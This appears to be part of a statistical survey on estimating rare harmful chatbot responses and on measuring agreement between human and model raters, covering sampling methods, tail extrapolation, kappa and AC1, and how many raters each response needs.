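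Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model responds harmfully to a given request. They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. To reduce the sampling needed, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then sampled from the unsafe version and reweighted the responses to estimate the original model's probability of responding harmfully. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had sampled from the original model.

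The check on these estimates covers only rates down to about one in 10,000, because it compares them with 10,000 ordinary samples and excludes requests for which those samples contained no harmful response. Some published estimates are far lower, down to five in a trillion. They may be correct, but a low estimate could also mean that the unsafe version seldom fails in the way the real model does. In that case, most runs would miss the failure and give an estimate that is too low, while the rare run that hit it would give one that is far too high. The method also requires access to the model's weights and hundreds of labels per request. Angell and colleagues got these labels from a model judge, so any errors by that judge carry over into the estimate.

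An accurate estimate of the failure rate for one request may not help much in predicting the rate for another. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. Rewording the question without changing its meaning raised the estimate to 19%.

### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the input distribution is exactly specified and the goal is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to sample. They used language models with one, two or four layers, and the rare output was a particular token (a word or piece of a word). They found the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running the models on about four billion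 random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling did best, but for the rarest tokens it often finds no input that triggers them and returns an estimate of zero. The competing method, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. One version splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real cases into four billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that they aren't quite independent and that the method tends to overestimate rare events.

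Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each lead to a one-in-a-billion event. The method replaces the independence assumption with a fitted distribution of activations, which can also be wrong. Its estimates were less biased, but the older method did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tended to overestimate. All of this work concerns single tokens from tiny models. A team worried about dangerous medical advice can't name the token in advance and has no formula for the distribution of its users' inputs.

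### Extrapolating from near misses

A yes/no label gives no credit for a near miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, instead measured each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted it to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises from about −2.6 at one in a million to 0.4 at one half. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

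$$\log(\text{share of prompts scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

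Human raters could hardly supply the scores directly, since measuring an elicitation probability of 1% for one prompt takes hundreds of labels. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling, but this leaves out the many other ways a response could word the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and searched them for keywords. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time in that experiment.

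Extrapolation adds two assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line has to stay straight far beyond the data, and the small test has to include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one kind appears once in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 will probably miss it, and the line then describes only the milder kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum scored real user prompts marked as toxic by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast of the worst case was too low. In one example with 250 test prompts, it was too low by a factor of about 60. This is worrying for certification, because these were natural prompts rather than a contrived trap, and the errors were all in the dangerous direction. (They also found that fine-tuning a model can make its worst cases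 easier to forecast, but a team that does this has a new model to test.)

More flexible curves don't remove the problem, because the team then has to estimate the tail's shape from the same few extreme scores. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a series of checks to run before relying on such an estimate, including one for whether the estimate changes with the cut-off for extreme scores.

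### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis can combine a clean sample with other knowledge about the failure rate. Without such knowledge, it adds little, and the result depends on which prior is chosen to represent ignorance. After 3,000 clean labels, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1%, the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.064%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such disagreements as a reason to use a prior based on real information instead.

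Prior information has to be very strong to matter when failures are this rare. One kind of prior has the same effect as $b$ clean responses already seen, so after $n$ clean labels the upper limit on the failure rate becomes $3/(b+n)$. To claim a limit of one in a million after 3,000 labels, the team needs a prior equivalent to 2,997,000 clean responses. Almost all the confidence then comes from the prior. Millions of carefully checked conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot might justify some of that prior, if the team could show that the new version fails in the same ways and no more often.

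Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than passive sampling. In an illustration by Kaur, an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A hundred probes within the campaign still count as one trial, because the expert chooses each probe after seeing the last result. The calculation requires both percentages, which evaluators can measure only with reference models that resemble the one under test and are known to be unsafe or acceptable.

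### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers debated how to test for very rare failures three decades ago, when computers were taking over aircraft controls and civil aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to see even one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected time is over a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

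Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about the software's reliability and it runs for $t$ hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next $t$ hours. Likewise, after a chatbot gives 3,000 clean responses, the odds are about even that a failure will occur in the next 3,000, which a service with a million responses a day produces in about four minutes.

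Both papers also considered finding and fixing faults until the software is good enough, and predicting its reliability from the rate of improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data on six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take at least 45,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini would want a long failure-free run after each fix.

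Unlike a flight computer, a chatbot can be tested on millions of prompts in parallel at modest cost, but someone has to judge the responses. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct, had become more important. For a chatbot, the raters are the oracle. If they wrongly flagged even 0.01% of three million good responses, experts would have to correctly resolve all 300 false flags.

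The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on the evidence one can collect about it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, which they had never proposed. They favoured designs that demand less of any single program. At the time of their first paper, British nuclear guidelines did not allow engineers to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, which pushed engineers towards separate backup systems. A developer could similarly put a filter behind the chatbot. If the chatbot fails 0.1% of the time and the filter catches 99% of harmful text, one response in 100,000 should be a failure that gets past the filter, but that assumes the filter does equally well on this chatbot's failures. Programs that separate teams wrote for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and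 a filter might likewise fail where the chatbot does. To check, the developer would need many real failures, and at a 0.1% failure rate, 3,000 labelled responses would contain about three.

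## What agreement between raters shows

When each response gets only one label, the labels don't show when a rater has missed a failure or raised a false alarm. The team in the running example knows that its raters rejected 32 of 400 responses, but it doesn't know whether other people would have rejected the same 32. To find out, it needs different raters to label at least some of the responses again.

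If every response has a single correct yes/no label, comparing two raters' labels gives a lower limit on their average error rate. Exactly one rater is wrong whenever they disagree, so raters who disagree on 4% of items have an average error rate of at least 2%. Their disagreement rate doesn't give an upper limit, because both raters can make the same mistake.

### Five measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck: two people who each reject half the responses at random will agree on about half of them. The other common measures correct for luck with the formula

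$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The measures differ mainly in how they calculate $p_e$.

| Measure | Chance agreement $p_e$ | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | $\sum_q a_q b_q$ | two raters |
| Fleiss' kappa | $\sum_q \pi_q^2$ | several raters, with the same number of labels on every item |
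| Krippendorff's alpha | almost the same as Fleiss' kappa for plain categories | any number of raters, missing labels, rating scales |
| Gwet's AC1 | $\frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_q \pi_q(1-\pi_q)$ | two or more raters |

Here $a_q$ and $b_q$ are the shares of items that raters A and B put in category $q$, $\pi_q$ is that category's share of all the labels, and $Q$ is the number of categories. With more than two raters, $p_o$ is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over items. If two of three raters accept a response and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees.

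Krippendorff's alpha is usually written as $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the expected disagreement. This lets it weight disagreements by their size, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. AC2 is the version of AC1 that also uses such weights.

Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to use these coefficients instead of percent agreement, and to choose alpha when some raters skip items. This advice is reasonable for balanced labels, but safety labels are rarely balanced, and the coefficients can then give opposite impressions of the same data.

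### When failures are rare

Suppose that in each of two studies, two raters label 1,000 responses and agree on 960. Each rater rejects half the responses in the first study and 3% in the second.

| | Half rejected | 3% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 480 | 950 |
| Both reject | 480 | 10 |
| Only one rejects | 40 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

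In the first study, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is $(0.96-0.50)/0.50 = 0.92$. In the second, two raters who each rejected 3% of items at random would agree on $0.97^2 + 0.03^2$, or 94.2%, of items. The observed 96% is only slightly higher, so kappa is $(0.96-0.942)/(1-0.942) = 0.31$. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also 0.31. AC1's chance agreement in the second study is only $2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97$, or 5.8%, so the coefficient stays close to the raw 96%.

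Statisticians call the low value the kappa paradox, and many treat it as a defect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60% of items, and that AC1 is much more stable. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objects that kappa's chance term can rise towards 1 when it should never exceed one half.

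However, the low kappa is informative about rare failures. When one rater in the second study rejects a response, the other rejects it only a third of the time. Two raters who each rejected 3% of responses at random would get an AC1 of 0.94. When failures are this rare, a high AC1 mainly shows that both raters accept nearly everything. A reader who cares about the failures needs the counts, especially how many responses both raters rejected and how many only one did.

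Kappa is also exactly zero if one rater gives every item the same label, however often the other rater agrees. Specialists rated the quality of the test requests in *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether chatbots help professionals such as notaries and doctors breach their codes of ethics. One rating made up 98.2% of the labels, and kappa was 0.000 for a pair of raters who agreed 94.9% of the time. Anichkov and colleagues chose AC1 as their main coefficient before collecting any labels but also published kappa, which seems the right policy.

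### Intervals and cut-offs

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval too. The standard large-sample formula gives 0.90 to 0.94 for the kappa of 0.92 above, and 0.16 to 0.47 for the kappa of 0.31. The second interval is wider, even though both studies have 1,000 items, because almost all the information in the second study comes from the 50 responses that at least one rater rejected.

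Real studies often have far fewer items. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated the same 60 responses. Their kappa was 0.80 (interval 0.58 to 0.90) for how far a response soothed the user, and 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64) for how far it endorsed the user's view. The second interval runs from almost no agreement beyond chance to quite good agreement.

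Researchers usually interpret an agreement coefficient with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are conventions, and the choice of coefficient can change which one applies. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that two clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1 at all.

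No cut-off for an agreement coefficient guarantees anything about the failure rate, because the coefficient doesn't measure how far the labels are from the truth or in which direction. Fixing a cut-off in advance is still worthwhile because it stops a team from choosing a flattering standard afterwards. Anichkov and colleagues set a target of 0.80 for agreement on whether an answer violated a professional code. Their three pairs of specialists reached AC1 values of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.84, and they reported that the lowest was below the target.

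### Why raters disagree

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree, but not why. A careless rater may click the wrong button, two attentive raters may hold different views about what is acceptable, or the question may be unclear, so that raters interpret it differently. More training helps with carelessness, and better instructions help with unclear questions. If raters hold different views, the team has to decide whose views its claim is about.

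Kraus and Kroll call unwanted variation in raters' labels noise and the rest signal, and they place tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement comes from a mistake. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on a rater's own experience and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll expect raters to differ, though they warn that some of this disagreement is also noise. They suggest running a small pilot study and examining the disputed items before collecting the main labels.

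Asking raters to label some items twice helps separate noise from stable views. Suppose two raters agree on 94% of responses, and each labels the same responses again a month later. If each matches their own earlier labels only 94% of the time, they disagree with each other no more than with themselves. If each matches 99% of the time, most of their disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. On average, raters can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves, provided the repeated labels are independent. Raters who remember their earlier answers break that condition and look too consistent. Leaving a gap before the repeats and mixing them with new items can reduce this problem.

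Medical researchers check directly whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, three readers assessed scans of artificial hips and knees, and the study compared first readings with second readings as well as the readers with one another. Chatbot evaluations more often run this check on model judges, which can easily label the same item again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that model judges are often inconsistent with their own earlier scores. The result depends heavily on the judge and its settings. Anichkov and colleagues ran their judge three times on 300 answers at temperature zero and got identical verdicts. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 116 of 438 repeated comparisons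 at a higher temperature. The judges in that study were least consistent on pairs of answers of similar quality, where either verdict was defensible.

A consistent rater can still have a fixed bias, and such biases can be large even among experts. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Some psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, probably because they differed on how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. The average of their ratings might not be a clinical judgement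 that any of the three would accept.

Other studies of similar material report much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians sorted responses into categories such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", with a reliability of 0.77. Raters in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reached "substantial" agreement on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria developed with clinicians. Poor agreement is therefore not inevitable on this subject. But detailed criteria can also raise agreement by settling the disputed questions in advance. The clinicians' differences then affect which criteria are chosen, and agreement coefficients don't measure that effect.

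### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Sometimes a single rater sees two defensible answers. A comment may be an insult in one context and a joke in another, and the instructions may not specify which context to assume. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters must choose one answer anyway, the usual format, known as forced choice. Their alternative is to ask raters for a response set, which includes every answer that could reasonably apply.

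Their model divides a forced choice into the rater's view of which answers are reasonable and the rater's way of choosing among them. For a yes/no label,

$$\Pr(\text{reject}) = \theta_{\text{reject only}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{both}}$ is the share of raters who find both answers reasonable and $f$ is the chance that such a rater chooses "reject". Say that for some response 20% of raters would only reject, 50% would only accept, and 30% find both reasonable and pick one at random. Then 35% reject it. The result would be the same if 35% were sure it was unacceptable and 65% were sure it was fine.

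No number of forced-choice labels can distinguish these two cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets are recoverable only if raters are told what to do when several answers seem right, for example to choose a "maybe" option reserved for that situation. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to block anything that half of raters could reasonably reject. That developer would block the first response, because 50% of raters would include "reject" in their response set, but not the second.

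How raters label unclear comments also matters when choosing a model judge. Suppose people usually label them "toxic", while a model usually labels them "not toxic". Their forced choices will often differ, even if their underlying assessments of every comment are the same. A worse judge that happens to label unclear comments as people do can then get a better score.

To measure the damage, Guerdan and colleagues asked commercial models to judge items from 11 existing rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. They queried each model ten times per item in both formats. The human raters had given only forced choices, so the researchers simulated their response sets. They assumed various probabilities that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they saw in the models. They then picked the best judge by each of several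 agreement measures and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property is.

With nine models in the final version, judges selected in the standard way performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. This is the worst case and rests on simulated human answers, so it shows how badly standard validation could go wrong, not how badly it usually does. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity by response sets but came seventh under forced choice. When the simulated raters had few doubts, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of labels instead of only the majority label, did nearly as well as response sets.

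The remedy takes fairly little work. Guerdan and colleagues recommend writing instructions that settle doubtful cases, or collecting response sets if instructions can't settle them. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both those labels and response sets for a small subset of items. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, 100 such items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

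### How the handling of disagreement moves a result

Suppose a second rater labels all 400 responses in the running example and also rejects 32, of which 20 are the same ones. The raters agree on 94% of items, with a kappa of 0.59 and an AC1 of 0.93. The test for a failure rate below 10% allows at most 29 failures. The chatbot passes if a failure is a response that both raters reject (20 failures), but not if one rejection is enough (44 failures). Both rules are defensible (counting a single rejection makes sense for dangerous advice), but the 5% limit on false certification no longer holds if the team chooses between them after seeing the labels.

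*TenetBench* shows the same effect in published data. Three specialists labelled 660 answers to legitimate professional requests, and an adjudicator resolved their disagreements. By the adjudicated labels, 13.6% of the answers violated the relevant code. By majority vote, with the adjudicator only breaking ties, the rate was 18.9%. Of all the individual labels, 21.3% marked a violation. The gap between the first two rates means the adjudicator cleared at least 35 answers that a majority of the specialists had labelled as violations. These decisions may well have corrected real mistakes, but they make the result depend on one person's judgement.

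The choice of rule also affects how good the model judge looks. The judge found violations in 12.3% of the same answers. Anichkov and colleagues could not distinguish this from the adjudicated rate of 13.6%, and concluded that people flag these answers no less often than the judge does. Compared with the majority vote, however, the judge's rate is about a third too low.

Excluding raters also changes the standard. Casu and colleagues asked six volunteers to compare 120 pairs of answers, then excluded one who agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). The remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other chose a winner, which suggests that they differed mostly over how large a difference had to be to choose a winner. When both raters chose a winner, their average kappa was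 0.68.

Some rater always agrees least, and removing that person will raise the average agreement whether they were careless or had an unusual opinion. Casu and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they hadn't asked for reasons. They did find that, on pairs where both the judge and the annotator chose a winner, the same judge came first with five annotators, with all six, and with the majority label, though the middle of the ranking changed. Failing an attention check like the one Kraus and Kroll used is a better reason to exclude a rater, since it doesn't depend on whether the rater shares the others' opinions.

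### Agreement figures from Meta and OpenAI

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot, is an early example of a large developer publishing agreement figures. Three people compared each pair of responses, for about 4,000 prompts, on a seven-point scale of helpfulness. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models. The raters differed a lot on individual responses, but 4,000 prompts can still give a precise average. If the prompts were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a 50% win rate would be about 1.5 percentage points. Low agreement doesn't stop that average from estimating what a random rater prefers, but it makes the average a poor guide to what any particular user will prefer.

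For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from a new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the responses, a level OpenAI calls "fair".

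OpenAI didn't publish a chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa, and readers can't calculate one because it also didn't publish the share of responses that clinicians called undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician called half the responses undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if each called 20% undesirable. The low end of the second range is close to chance agreement.

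This disagreement doesn't necessarily undermine the reported improvement. Suppose each clinician is right 85% of the time, on good and bad responses alike, and their errors are independent. Two of them would then agree 74.5% of the time, in the middle of OpenAI's range. If the true rate of bad responses fell from 40% to 20%, these clinicians would reject 43% and then 29%. Random error would make a reduction of one half look like a reduction of about one third, so the published improvement would be too small. The argument fails if the clinicians could tell which model they were rating, or if they disagreed because of different clinical views, in which case another group of clinicians might find a different improvement.

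### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

People often treat the agreement between raters as the highest score a model judge could reach. Casu and colleagues take this view of their own task. They scored each annotator against the other four, which gave 0.30 to 0.41 on a chance-corrected scale. The best model scored 0.32 against all five. "Their disagreement sets the ceiling", they conclude. The suicide-risk study found something similar: adding GPT-4o as one more rater lowered the reliability only from 0.77 to 0.76. (The close match still left 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, or 4.5%, in which the model gave a milder rating to a response that a clinician considered potentially very harmful.)

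Other studies report scores above this supposed ceiling. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), which tested chatbots that adapt to a user's knowledge, the average AC2 was 0.72 between people and 0.79 between a model judge and the combined human score. In *TenetBench*, the AC1 on violations was at most 0.84 between pairs of specialists, and 0.915 between the judge and the adjudicated label.

The explanation is mostly arithmetic. When three of the clinicians, each right 85% of the time, vote on an item, the majority is right 94% of the time because voting cancels some individual mistakes. A model that is also right 85% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with that vote on 81% of items. Two clinicians agree with each other on only 74.5%, yet the model is no more accurate than either of them. *What Users Cannot See* cautions that, in its own results, a model's agreement with the average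 of two experts can exceed the experts' agreement with each other without the model having outperformed either. Averaging also made human ratings more reliable in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), where single ratings had modest reliability (0.49 to 0.55) but averaged ratings were acceptable. A fair comparison scores each person and the model against the same reference, which excludes that person's labels.

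Human disagreement limits how often a model can agree with a randomly chosen person, but this limit is higher than the rate at which two raters agree with each other. If 60% of people would accept a response and 40% would reject it, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, and no model can do better on such responses. The same model scores 100% when compared with the majority label. On questions with a factual answer, such as whether a drug dose is safe, the 60% limit applies only to agreement with people, and a model may have to disagree with most of them to be correct.

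## How many raters each response needs

When raters disagree, a study's result depends on which raters the team hired. The running example's standard error of 1.4 points assumes 400 independent labels, as if a different person had judged each response. If three people supplied all 400 labels, 1.4 points is far too small.

### The variance of an average label

Suppose $K$ raters each label all $N$ responses, and write rater $r$'s label on response $i$ (1 for acceptable, 0 for not) as

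$$Y_{ir} = \mu + a_i + b_r + e_{ir}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall acceptance rate, $a_i$ is how much more acceptable response $i$ is than average, and $b_r$ is how much more lenient rater $r$ is than average. The residual $e_{ir}$ covers everything else, such as one rater's particular objection to one response, or a slip of the mouse. If the responses and the raters are both random samples, the variance of the average label is

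$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{NK}.$$

Adding prompts doesn't shrink the rater term. Suppose raters' acceptance rates average 92% with a standard deviation of 6 points, so a fairly lenient rater accepts 98% of responses and a fairly strict one accepts 86%. With three raters, the rater term alone gives a standard error of $6/\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.5 points.

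At a 92% acceptance rate, a single label has a variance of $0.92 \times 0.08 = 0.0736$. The rater part is $0.06^2 = 0.0036$, only 5% of the total. Suppose the rest consists of 0.03 for items and 0.04 for the residual. Different ways of organizing the labelling then give very different precision:

| Design | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 raters, one response each | 400 | 1.4 points |
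| 40 raters, 10 responses each | 400 | 1.6 points |
| 3 raters, about 133 responses each | 400 | 3.7 points |
| 3 raters, all 400 responses each | 1,200 | 3.6 points |
| 30 raters, all 400 responses each | 12,000 | 1.4 points |

Having all three raters label every response triples the cost but improves precision by only a tenth of a point. The resulting 1,200 labels have an effective sample size of about 56. Percent agreement would not show this problem, because two of these raters would still agree on about 91% of responses.

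The rater term matters only if the claim is about more people than the ones who did the labelling. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its essay raters as a random sample because the aim is to generalize beyond them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, advises treating the raters as fixed if a specific set of models is in use. The team could legitimately limit its claim to the verdicts of its three named raters, and the standard error for 1,200 labels would then be 1.0 point instead of 3.6.

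Three raters are also too few to estimate well how much raters differ. If their acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, and such rates roughly follow a normal curve, a 95% interval for the standard deviation in the whole rater population runs from about 3 to 38 points. The interval for the average therefore needs a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points.

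### Spreading labels over more responses

If every response gets its own fresh raters, nobody's leniency affects more than one response, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{NK}.$$

When the total number of labels $NK$ is fixed, how the team divides them affects only the item term, which is smallest when each response gets one label. With the variances above, 1,200 labels give a standard error of 0.8 points on 1,200 responses, 1.1 points on 400 responses with three raters each, and 1.7 points on 120 responses with ten raters each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt for yes/no comparisons, which shows that under certain assumptions, labelling new items can be better than repeating labels when the budget is large.

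The answer changes if prompts are expensive. When a new response costs $c$ times as much as a label, the best number of raters per response is

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}.$$

If a doctor has to write each prompt, at ten times the price of a label, this gives about four raters.

A study that compares several systems can remove much of the rater effect by having the same person judge every system's answer to a prompt. A harsh rater then lowers all the scores together. The tutorial on language models as raters calls the remaining error "relative error" because it includes only what changes the ranking. "Absolute error" also includes shifts that all the systems share.

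In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested ways of allocating ratings for machine translation at Google. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three raters for every document. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the nearly 140,000 ratings, and measured how often a repeated study would preserve the direction of every significant difference found in the first. For English–German, giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled this probability compared with assigning translations freely. One rating per document also gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

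Riley and colleagues found conflicting results on how to divide the work among raters. English–German rankings were more stable when all raters did equal amounts, but English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. The English–Chinese raters agreed less than the English–German raters about single documents but more about the overall ranking, so each of them tended to reach the same ranking after enough documents. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with training to reduce the noise on single documents. They studied rankings, so their results don't directly show how to estimate one system's failure rate.

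### Comparing models with the range of human opinion

One label per response is a poor design for measuring how opinion divides on each response. Suppose 60% of people would accept each response in a set. Model A, used as a judge, accepts each one 60% of the time, which matches people exactly. Model B accepts half of them 70% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If the team collects one human label and one model label per response, both models agree with the human 52% of the time, and no number of responses will separate them. With 100 human labels and 100 model labels per response, the team can detect B's ten-point errors.

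Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, whose final version appeared in 2026, studied this problem by simulation, because no existing dataset has enough labels per item. Their simulator works as follows:

1. It fits a two-stage distribution to a real dataset. The first stage draws an average rating and a spread for each item, and the second draws $K$ human ratings of that item.
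2. Model A draws its own $K$ ratings from the same distribution, so it imitates the human population perfectly.
3. Model B does the same after a random shift of each item's average, by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction.
4. A metric scores how much closer A is to the human ratings than B is.
5. The simulator repeats all this thousands of times and compares the scores with those from a null case, in which it mixes the two models' ratings together.

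A budget of $N \times K$ human labels is large enough if the average p-value is below 0.05. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a power of about 75%.

The main metric was mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average rating and the human average on each item, averaged over items. On a collection of social media comments rated for toxicity, Homan and colleagues needed 500 labels for shifts of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They needed 2,000 for shifts of up to 0.1 and 10,000 for shifts of up to 0.05. For the smallest shifts, two of the seven datasets required 100,000 labels, and no label budget was enough for a set of tweets about Brexit. The best designs for small differences usually had 100 raters per item. Homan and colleagues conclude that a study with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item.

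They also scored the models by "wins", the share of items on which model A is closer to the human average. They argue that adding items should help more than adding raters under this metric, because a slight change in an item's average rarely changes which model is closer. Their results on real data mostly don't show this. For shifts of up to 0.1, the best number of raters per item for wins was 100 in six of the seven datasets.

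*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulator to categorical labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Model B's label probabilities are a mixture of the human ones and random noise. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common label matches the most common human label. With 30% noise on the toxicity data, detecting a significant difference in accuracy required 2,500 labels, and one rater per comment worked best. Detecting a significant difference in total variation, which compares the full distributions of labels, required 1,000 labels, and 120 raters per comment worked best.

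When the number of labels is fixed, using more raters per comment can make accuracy less reliable for identifying the better model. In simulations with 20% noise and 2,500 labels, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per comment, but only 41% of the time with 100 raters on each of 25 comments. Many of the remaining cases with 100 raters must have been ties.

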